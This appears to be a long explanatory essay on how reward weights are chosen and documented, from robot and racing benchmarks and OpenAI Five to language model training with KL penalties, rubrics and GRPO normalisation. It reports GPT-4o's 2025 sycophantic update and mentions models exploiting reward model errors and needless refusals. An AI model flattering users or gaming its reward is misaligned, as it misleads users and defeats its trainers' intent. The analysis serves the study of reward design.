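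Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's winning rewards with those the benchmarks' designers had written for 29 tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks from Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's earlier simulator, and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. Those 24 tasks are 83 per cent of the 29, so the reported figure seems to include ties.

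### What it means to beat the human reward

Ma and colleagues trained every robot with PPO settings already tuned to make the human rewards work well, which favoured those rewards. But Eureka selected its rewards using the same metric that later decided the comparison, while the human rewards were fixed. A closer test of human skill would give an expert the same 400 training runs and the same metric.

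The metric was success or failure for the two-handed tasks and varied from task to task in Isaac Gym. To combine the Isaac Gym scores, Ma and colleagues measured how much Eureka's reward and the human reward each improved on training with the metric alone, then divided Eureka's improvement by the human reward's. If the metric alone scores 10, the human reward 11 and Eureka's reward 13, the normalised score is 3, although Eureka's reward scores only 2 points more than the human reward. As with human-normalised Atari scores, tasks with a small gap between the baseline and the human score can dominate the average.

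A designer may also want things the metric doesn't measure. In a separate test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to improve. GPT-4 then revised the reward based on those comments. The new runner was slightly slower than the one Eureka had produced using the metric, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it. Ma and colleagues judged its gait safer and more stable.

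Human-written rewards also depend on the algorithm they were tuned for. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained the G1 humanoid with a MuJoCo Playground reward tuned for PPO. PPO produced a natural walk, but their own algorithm, FastTD3, produced abrupt arm movements that made the policy unusable on a real robot. They strengthened the penalties until FastTD3 produced a smooth walk. With the new reward, PPO trained slowly and produced a walk too slow to be useful. So a generated reward that beats a human one under PPO might lose to it under another algorithm, and *Eureka*'s main comparison can't rule this out.

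### Racing without a task metric

Eureka needs a metric, and some goals have no good one. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, wanted a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that would win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. (Michel Ma led this study and Yecheng Jason Ma led *Eureka*.) They compared their drivers with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts and game designers had refined by hand.

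GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions in each of four rounds. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgments, using the alignment coefficient that Muslimani's group had tested on practitioners. Each of the five was used to train a driver, and GPT-4.1 compared the drivers in pairs, using video and game data. One of the researchers then watched the winning driver and wrote comments for the next round.

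Michel Ma and colleagues ran the whole process ten times. They had set limits on collision time and time off the track at the worst values among five GT Sophy agents. All ten final drivers stayed within these limits, and three had a better average finishing place than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten drivers stayed within the limits. The evaluation counted a driver as last if it exceeded a limit even slightly, but applied no penalty within the limits.

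GPT-4.1's choices agreed with those of people who knew the game 74 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the people agreed with one another (79 per cent). The filter probably helped little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict the winners clearly better than chance, and each run collected at most 40.

The 200 generated functions used similar terms, all including some form of reward for progress, avoiding collisions and staying on the track. When the researchers refitted only the weights, the functions matched the best one with an average correlation of nearly 1. This suggested that poor weights explained the poor drivers, so the researchers took the final reward functions from two unsuccessful runs and adjusted the weights until the rewards on recorded laps matched those of the best function. They also rescaled the rewards to the same size and trained new drivers.

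The two rewards were almost perfectly correlated, but one produced a better driver. With the other, the driver finished higher than before but had more collisions and didn't match the results from the reference reward.

One possible reason is that collisions are rare. Suppose the reward for progress varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, and one step in 10,000 has a collision that subtracts 10. A second reward that ignores collisions would have a correlation of 0.995 with the first. The recorded laps also came from other drivers, and a new driver can reach situations that rarely occur in those laps. Readers can't check whether the weights are the cause, because the study lists GT Sophy's reward terms without their weights and describes the generated functions only by category.

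### Judging robots from video

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, also use a model as a judge, but the model has to describe what went wrong. In their system, RDA, GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks, writes reward functions and examines images of the trained robots. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, picks the reward function with the highest average score, and rewrites that function to correct the faults it described.

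The expert baseline uses the dense rewards, which give feedback at every step, from 12 robot-arm tasks in ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks in HumanoidBench. Lee and colleagues measured success with the benchmarks' own tests. They measured alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate videos from 1 to 5 on how well the robot had followed the instruction. They also reran Eureka with GPT-5.

| Reward | ManiSkill: alignment | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: alignment | HumanoidBench: success |
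|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible alignment score. But they report 0.08 for the human reward on one task, so they must have used a different conversion.

The human rewards may have done poorly on HumanoidBench partly because of the training algorithm and the instructions used for scoring. Every robot trained with soft actor-critic for ten million steps, and a different algorithm might have produced better results with the same reward. Seo and colleagues used FastTD3 to solve a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours, though those may not include the four tasks in this comparison. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their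 own and scored the existing human rewards against them.

In one task, the instruction was for a humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the humanoid to throw the package. An early RDA reward led it to lean its torso against the package and push. The package reached the target every time, but the alignment score was only 0.30. GPT-5 then multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing without both hands brought almost no reward. After further revisions, the alignment score reached 0.68.

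GPT-5 also seems to reuse the same numbers across tasks. In two of the printed examples, pushing the package and plugging in a charger, it gave success a weight of 8. The other terms add up to at most 1.1 points a step for the package and at most 6.8 for the charger. Success is therefore worth about seven steps of the other terms at their maximum in the package task, but little more than one step in the charger task.

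### Who makes the value judgment

In Eureka, the benchmark's designers made the decisive judgment when they wrote the task metric. GPT-4's reward weights are a means to a higher score on that metric, so even a strange weight is kept if the score goes up. The Gran Turismo researchers decided what to ask for and how many collisions to tolerate, but left most of the choices between drivers to GPT-4.1.

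RDA leaves more to the model. The printed instruction for the package task doesn't mention hands. GPT-5 interpreted "maintain contact" as contact with both hands, and from then on counted pushing with the torso as a fault. Many people would agree, but someone who only wanted the package moved might not. The selection rule also contains weights. It averages the package task's seven subtasks, so they count equally without anyone having to justify it. Replacing a lean with firm contact from both hands therefore raises the average by 0.07, as much as going from partial to full credit for stopping the package at the target.

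An automated search can produce overfitted rewards, as people can by hand. Eureka used PPO with the same settings to select its rewards and to score them, and RDA used soft actor-critic for both steps. Retraining each winning reward with another algorithm would test for overfitting and take little compute compared with the search. Michel Ma and colleagues checked a related risk. They searched with short training runs, most of which reused experience from earlier drivers, and then trained the final rewards from scratch for five times as long.

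The search can also find behaviour that the judge overrates. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings to reduce bias from GPT-5 rating its own choices, although both models come from OpenAI and may make similar errors. On two test tasks, increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 and success from 0.20 to 1.00. A program measures success, and RDA doesn't use that measure to pick the winner, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from errors in the judge's ratings.

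## OpenAI Five and proposals for documenting reward choices

OpenAI Five, a system of five neural networks, learned to play the computer game Dota 2 using reward weights that people set by hand and later published in full. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each defend a base. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, called the ancient. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions by two games to none.

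The table lists the main components of the reward from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). "Team" rewards go to all five heroes, and "solo" rewards go only to the hero concerned.

| Event | Weight | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tier 1 tower | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a tier 3 tower | 4.5 | Team |
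| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | Solo |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | Solo |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | Solo |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Solo |

The team wrote this reward once, at the start of the project, based on its knowledge of the game. According to an OpenAI progress post (2018), most of the terms are statistics that human players use to judge how they are doing.

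OpenAI Five's reward function gives killing an enemy hero a weight of −0.6. A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, so the designers used the negative weight to reduce the total. A weight can therefore be negative even when the designers want to encourage the behavior.

### Sharing and scaling the reward

Berner and colleagues subtract the average reward of the opposing team from each hero's reward. If each of the ten heroes collects 100 units of gold, each gains 0.6 points and loses 0.6, so the two teams can't both score well by gathering gold without fighting.

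Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so the last minutes produce more gold and kills than the first. To stop training from concentrating on those last minutes, the designers multiply every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. After 45 minutes, a typical game length, the factor is about 0.1. A barracks would be worth more than a win at the start of the game, but after 45 minutes it is worth 0.6 points, while a win is still worth 5.

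A third adjustment, "team spirit", moves reward from the individual to the team. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is m, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)·ρ + τ·m

where τ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. When τ is 0, a hero that dies loses the whole point. When τ is 1, each of the five heroes loses 0.2. A tier 1 tower brings every hero 2.25 points at either setting, so on these two rows alone, one tower makes up for 2.25 of a hero's own deaths at the first setting and 11.25 at the second.

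Berner and colleagues wanted a final τ, the weight on the team's average reward, of 1 because only the team can win. They started at 0.3 because an individual reward makes it easier for each network to learn which of its own actions helped. In short test runs, a τ of 0 worked best at first, but 0.5 soon did better.

The discount factor also changed during training, and it affects the trade-offs at least as much as the reward coefficients do. Berner and colleagues express it as a horizon, the length of play over which future rewards count, which they raised from 60 seconds to 840. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win half an hour away adds about 0.0002 points to the return, less than one unit of gold gained now. With a horizon of 840 seconds, it adds about 0.59 points, about the same as 98 units of gold gained at the start of a game.

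### Training on wins alone

The designers wanted only to win, so the other rows are there to help the networks learn. OpenAI tested how much they helped in an earlier version of the system that played one-on-one matches. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly. It reached a skill rating of 70, about semi-professional level, while the best agent with the full reward reached 90.

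Berner and colleagues repeated the test on a small scale with full teams. The agent trained on wins alone reached a rating of 155, well above the rating of about 105 for a simple scripted program, but it needed much more experience than an agent trained on the full reward. It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights later in the game. The researchers also gave it a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

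The extra terms probably affected the final agent too, since Berner and colleagues think the reward influenced its style of play. They also describe one case in which the reward did not reflect the real goal of winning. While debugging, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the new version won about 55 per cent of its games against the old one. Its shaped reward was about the same, which they believe is why training had never found the improvement.

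### What the published table leaves out

Berner and colleagues explain few of the reward weights in their table. They give no reason why a tier 3 tower is worth 4.5 points and a tier 4 tower, which stands closer to the ancient, only 2.25. They don't report testing any of these building weights separately. The curve that converts a hero's health into points deducts more than four times as many points for losing the last tenth of health as for losing the first. They set that curve once and never tuned it.

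The penalty for being in the wrong lane has a clearer history. Lanes are the three paths between the bases, and early agents tended to move along one of them as a group of five. The designers assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for straying. At 0.15 points a second, a hero lost more points for seven seconds in the wrong lane than for dying. A later experiment showed that the assignments had helped little.

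The table also has no dates. The designers made small changes to the reward when new versions of the game came out, but their dated list of changes to the system omits "improvements to partial reward weights", so readers can't tell which weights the agent was training on at a given time. A table of intended weights wouldn't reveal a programming error either. OpenAI's 2018 post describes a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, and the version with the bug still beat amateur teams.

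This reporting is still much fuller than in the driving papers, only one of which gave its complete reward and settings. But it records what the designers chose, with little about why they chose it or what else they tried.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers of reinforcement learning systems record their reasons for reward choices in a public document that regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups could check. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, their policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argued that these reports should be part of external oversight in safety-critical uses.

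*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) then provided a template for Reward Reports. Model cards, an existing type of document, describe a trained model at one point in time. A Reward Report also has a changelog, where designers record each revision after deployment, the reason for it and what they have learned since the previous revision.

Gilbert and colleagues filled in the template for several systems, including MovieLens, a film recommendation website that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. MovieLens isn't a reinforcement learning system in the usual sense, but its designers repeatedly retrain it on users' ratings. The next table summarises the template's six parts and some of the answers for MovieLens.

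| Part of the report | What it asks | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and since when? | The GroupLens research group, since August 1997 |
| Optimisation intent | What is the goal, and which measures are in the reward or deliberately outside it? | Rank films by predicted rating and popularity; monitor the number of active users but don't optimise it |
| Institutional interface | Whom does it affect, and how can they object? | Users and researchers, through a public forum; film producers are out of scope |
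| Implementation | How did the designers build the reward and scale its terms? | 0.9 × rating rank + 0.1 × popularity rank |
| Evaluation | How do they test it? | Accuracy, diversity and popularity of recommendations on recorded data |
| Maintenance | When will they revise the report, and what has changed? | A history of the site's versions |

Both ranks in the MovieLens formula run from 0 to 1, and popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. Suppose one film has a rating rank of 0.80 and a popularity rank of 0.20, and another has 0.75 and 0.90. The first scores 0.74 and the second 0.765, so the site lists the second one first. Before version 4.0, the site ranked films by predicted rating alone, so it would have listed the first one first.

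The report justifies the mixture with evidence that it makes users more satisfied. That is a better reason than most benchmark weights have, and someone could check it. But this justification doesn't explain why popularity gets a weight of 0.1 and not 0.05 or 0.2. The template includes questions about how the designers decided on the scaling, why they preferred a learned system to a hand-designed one, and whether they tried other algorithms, but it has no separate question about weights they tried and rejected.

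Another example, for a traffic controller on a Californian motorway, describes a real research project but an imaginary deployment. It illustrates the use of the changelog with a story in which the controller slows diesel vehicles near an exit and their drivers divert through residential streets. After residents complain, officials discover the cause from earlier entries. The controller's reward is the average traffic speed, up to a target of 25 metres per second, minus 0.1 for each second by which a controlled car's gap to the car in front falls short of one second. A controlled car following half a second behind another therefore reduces the reward by 0.05, the same as if all the traffic were moving 0.05 metres per second slower.

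That is a very small penalty for tailgating, and the report's only explanation is that stakeholders agreed on the parameters "according to specific desired behaviors". Gilbert and colleagues invented this answer to illustrate their template, so a company using the template could presumably give an equally vague answer and consider it sufficient.

### The cost of writing reports, and who has written them

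The template has 26 headings, most with several questions, and in the traffic example, three public agencies would meet about every six weeks. This much work might be reasonable for a motorway, but it is a lot to ask of a student training a simulated robot. OpenAI Five's designers made more than twenty major changes in ten months, as well as small changes to the reward. Software can log new reward weights automatically, so most of the extra work would be writing down the reasons.

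Some designers won't know why they chose a weight. In the Hungry Thirsty study, one participant admitted to picking an "arbitrary small value", and OpenAI's team relied on its intuition about the game. Recording "We guessed, and it worked" would still be useful, because it would warn people who copy the weight that nobody had tested it. However, a form that has a field for reasons may encourage designers to make some up afterwards.

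Outsiders can fill in even less of a report. Although Meta's team helped Gilbert and colleagues with their report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, the sections on measurement and engineering tricks are empty. The section on the reward gives a general aim of minimising safety risk but no weights. As of January 2023, the changelog recorded no refinements to the chatbot.

Most signs of uptake come from the framework's creators. They invited the public to contribute reports through GitHub, and on the project's website, Reward Reports, they acknowledge that many questions remain about where the framework applies. Nathan Lambert, one of the creators, also wrote a unit on it for an online course run by the AI company Hugging Face. In *Deep RL Course documentation*, he argues that private companies build some of the most influential systems with little regulation, so "the burden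 of documentation falls on the public". None of this establishes whether companies, conferences or standards bodies have adopted the reports.

### Leaving the weights to the user

Software can also leave the weights out of the benchmark. MO-Gymnasium, the library with the four-part Lunar Lander reward, returns a list of rewards at each step, one for each objective. The user can combine them with any weights or train a set of agents that make different trade-offs. According to the June 2023 announcement of version 1.0, included in the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024), the library's tasks have no predefined weights. In October 2024 the developers added instructions for recovering the standard rewards, along with a test that the tasks match Gymnasium's.

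Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* page lists two objectives, forward speed and control cost, and gives their weights in the standard Humanoid task as [1.25, 0.1]. This shows that the standard task is one choice among many. A user can see that one unit of squared action offsets 0.08 metres per second of speed, and can try [1, 0.5] instead. The page also notes that the scale of the control cost changed after version 4, so the same weights can produce different trade-offs in different versions.

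The list can also show what a standard reward leaves out. Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper* page gives the objectives as forward speed, jumping height and control cost. On that page, the standard Hopper reward weights them [1, 0, 0.001], so it gives no weight to how high the robot jumps.

Somebody still has to choose the objectives, and these still contain some of the old weights. According to Farama Foundation's *MO-Ant* page, every objective includes the survival bonus and the contact cost. A user therefore can't change the bonus separately, and its size depends on the sum of the weights on the objectives. With weights of 1 on forward speed, 0 on sideways speed and 0.5 on control cost, an Ant that stays up receives a bonus of 1.5 per step instead of 1. Doubling the weight on control cost, perhaps to get a calmer gait, raises the bonus to 2.

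The MO-Humanoid page doesn't mention the survival bonus. A weighted sum of speed and effort can't reproduce a reward that also includes 5 points for staying upright, so either the listed objectives already include the bonus or the instructions are incomplete. The MO-Ant page has a small mistake, like those in Gym's documentation. Its instructions for recovering Ant-v5 create version 4 of the task, although its version history lists the contact forces as new in version 5.

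## GPT-4o and the weights between rewards in language model training

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published two accounts of the problem. Both describe a problem with the balance between training signals, and in the second those signals are rewards.

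In this kind of training, the language model is the policy. It writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) adds that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked good separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

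Adding a new reward can change which answer scores higher, even if nobody lowers the weight on the old one. Suppose the main reward has a weight of 1 and gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of w, the candid answer scores 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.9w. The candid answer scores higher only while w is below 0.75.

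*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who found it interesting that OpenAI had not used such a reward before and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. According to the first account, OpenAI also teaches its models with thumbs ratings, so the new element was probably the separate reward rather than the data.

### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But thumbs ratings are one of the measures in such trials, so the trial partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. Eureka's comparison with human-written rewards had a similar weakness.

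OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI writes that the set of reward signals and "their relative weighting" shape a model's behaviour, but it gives no weights in either account. It also doesn't explain what the main reward measured, or report what happens if the same model trains without the thumbs reward, which would show how much of the flattery came from that reward and how much from the other changes. As a remedy, OpenAI promises to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it doesn't give a number for that weight either.

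### The KL coefficient

Developers usually write the training objective for a language model as

average reward − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of a reference model, often the same model before this stage of training. β is the KL coefficient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for the KL penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. A reward model, a network fitted to judgments of which answers are better, is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data, and the penalty keeps the language model's answers close to those.

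For a single prompt, the policy that maximises this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

(reference probability of y) × exp(reward of y / β)

Suppose there are only two possible answers, a short one of 200 words and a long one of 700. The reference model gives the short answer 90 per cent of the time and the long one 10 per cent of the time. The reward is 0.6 for the short answer and 0.8 for the long one. The table shows what happens if a developer changes β or subtracts a penalty for every 100 words.

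| β | Penalty per 100 words | Reward, short | Reward, long | Probability of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4% |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 makes the model usually give the long answer, although the reward hasn't changed. In the third row, the long answer still has the higher reward, but the difference is too small to outweigh the reference model's tendency to answer briefly.

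Recent work uses much smaller coefficients. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 0.001, as does *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 0. Zichen Liu and colleagues also use 0, explaining that when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one, the check is equally accurate however far the model has moved, so the penalty loses its main purpose.

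How far a model may drift depends on how often the reference model is replaced, as well as on the coefficient. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same report, that meant about 26 replacements over 10,400 training steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it drifted in total.

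### Penalties for length

Long answers take more computing time and can be tedious to read, but a model may need the extra words to reason. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning became much longer during reinforcement learning. The researchers added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and grew until the reward reached zero at 16,000. Accuracy fell from 24.6 to 20.9 per cent. The median reasoning length was then about 4,000 tokens, half the length at which the penalty began, so training had shortened reasoning well beyond what the penalty required.

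*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), on answering questions in one language from evidence in English, gives enough detail to calculate how its reward trades length against language. The reward includes 0.5 points for answering in the right language and up to 1 point for length. The length score is full up to 3,500 characters, then falls by 0.1 for every extra 1,000, so an answer of 8,500 characters loses as much as one written entirely in the wrong language. The researchers say they began with equal weights on language, grounding in the evidence and a judge's score, then halved the language weight so that it wouldn't dominate early training. They don't compare it with the weight on length, which is twice as large.

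### Adding scores and switching between them

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. The format score rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers. The model often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for DeepSeek-R1 the developers added a third score, the share of words in the target language.

The language score is worth at most one point, so if a correct answer also earns one point, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one in the same format. The score can still affect which correct answers the model learns to give. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the reasoning in one language, left mathematics results about the same and slightly lowered coding results. DeepSeek measured this loss and kept the score anyway because people find the output more readable, which makes the choice an unusually clear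 value judgment.

Safety and helpfulness scores are harder to add together, because a high enough helpfulness score could make up for a dangerous answer. Meta avoided a plain sum in Llama 2 (2023) by training a separate reward model for each. It used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. DeepSeek-R1 has a simpler rule, which puts each general query in either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and scores the answer only with the matching reward model. The model therefore isn't penalized for unhelpfulness when it needlessly refuses a query in the safety dataset. Dangerous answers to queries in the helpfulness dataset also get no safety score, whereas Meta's rule could still apply one when the prompt wasn't marked as risky.

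Using a switch instead of a weight involves other choices: Meta's threshold of 0.15, the rule for sorting queries, and the share of each type in training. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024), a language model checked each answer against short statements, such as that a refusal contained an apology, and a program added a weighted sum of the results to a reward model's score. The researchers fitted those weights to example answers ranked under a written policy, so the judgment lay mainly in the policy and the ranking.

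DeepSeek also used its preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of training, because longer exposure could lead the model to exploit errors in those rewards. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The 400-step limit is a hand-set restriction on a reward model's influence, although it doesn't appear in the reward formula.

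### Points in a rubric

A rubric splits the judgment of an answer into a list of criteria, each with its own points. OpenAI built HealthBench, its test of medical answers, with 262 physicians, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, a language model decides whether the answer meets it, and each conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has. A criterion to which the physicians gave ten points can therefore make up half the score in one conversation and a tenth in another.

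*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned rubrics into training rewards for medicine and science. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled them by importance. In one version, the researchers gave each label a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

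One example is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric has two essential criteria, one of which is recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. It also has three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose recommendation scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose but omits two of the important explanations scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74. The answer without the requested dose therefore receives the higher reward.

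The language model had also assigned 5 points to each essential criterion and −1 to the pitfall, so the pitfall counted a fifth as much. Under the fixed weights, it counts nine tenths as much. A blank answer also scores 0.17 under these weights if the judge decides that it avoids the pitfall.

Gunjal and colleagues justify unequal weights by arguing that factual correctness must outweigh style. They don't explain the particular values, and they warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Their best results overall came from giving a language model the whole rubric and asking it for a single score, which leaves the trade-offs to that model. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training with the full rubrics produced a score of 37.2 per cent, and training without the importance labels produced 38.8 per cent. The difference is small enough that the labels may not have mattered,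 perhaps because a good answer usually meets most of the criteria.

The treatment of negative points also varies. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* describes a score that can fall below zero. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds points for each fault avoided, and its score never falls below zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a veto instead. An answer with a listed fault loses its credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion, so nothing else in that answer can make up for the fault. Some trade-off remains across answers, as it did across steps for the Control Suite's Hopper, because higher scores on other answers can make up for an occasional fault.

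### How normalisation changes a weight

A developer can state every weight and still train the model on different ones. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage,

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each question its own implicit weight.

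If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a group of eight answers with four correct has a standard deviation of 0.5, and dividing by it doubles each reward's difference from the average. With seven correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it triples the differences. For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the multiplier as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. When 99 per cent are correct, the multiplier is about 10.

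The formula's effect is milder than *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes. The paper says it gives the strongest signal for questions that are almost decided and a very weak one for evenly split questions. Ignoring signs, the advantages add up to 5.3 in the group with seven correct answers and 8 in the evenly split one. Without normalisation, the totals are 1.75 and 4. The evenly split question's total is therefore about 2.3 times the other's before normalisation and about 1.5 times afterwards, so it still has the larger influence.

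The division applies to the reward but not the KL penalty, so in the group with seven correct answers, a point of reward counts three times as much against the penalty as the stated β implies.

Zichen Liu and colleagues found a second hidden weight in GRPO, which also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. The division therefore weakens the penalty for long wrong answers and favours short answers among correct ones. Several popular programs for PPO, the older algorithm, made the same division before GRPO existed, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. The researchers' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

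With more than one reward, normalisation can cancel a weight completely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus w for a short one, and a group has two short and two long answers. If all four are wrong, the short answers score w and the long ones 0. After normalisation, their advantages are 1 and −1 whether w is 1 or 0.1. The next table gives the lead of a short answer over a long one that is equally correct. In the mixed group, one short and one long answer are correct.

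| Method | Group | Lead with w = 1 | Lead with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add rewards, then normalise (GRPO) | Mixed | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Add rewards, then normalise (GRPO) | All wrong | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Add rewards, subtract the average only (Dr. GRPO) | Either | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Normalise each reward, then weight and add (GDPO) | Either | 2.00 | 0.20 |

With GRPO, lowering the weight on brevity to 0.1 has the intended effect only on questions where some of the model's answers are correct and others aren't. On questions that the model always or never solves, the training signal depends only on brevity.

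The method in the last row comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a related loss of information in GRPO. Suppose there are two requirements, and one answer meets neither while another meets one. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and it gives the same advantages if the second answer meets both requirements. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which produces ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, and then rescales the totals across the whole batch of questions. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising discards information about the trade-offs between them. *Decomposer* (2026) warns that a reward that varies widely can dominate the sum, even if the developer gave other rewards substantial weights.

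Separate normalisation can exaggerate small differences. If a reward differs by only 0.01 between the answers in a group, GDPO scales that difference up to the size of the gap between right and wrong. The weights then apply to how each answer compares with others in its group, not to the reward values the developer specified.

In tests of a small model calling software tools, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and correct formatting was 81 and 76 per cent respectively. GRPO without the standard deviation never learned the format. This may be because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could dominate the raw sum.

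### When changing a weight has little effect

Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm. It clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

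Normalisation can't be the only reason, because GDPO keeps the weights. The researchers' explanation is that brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, so the model earns the length reward first, whatever its weight. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows GDPO's results on AIME.

| Model | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
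| Length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this condition, lowering the length weight steadily relaxed the limit. But the condition doesn't determine how much accuracy would justify a long answer. A user who pays for each token might still prefer the second row to the third.

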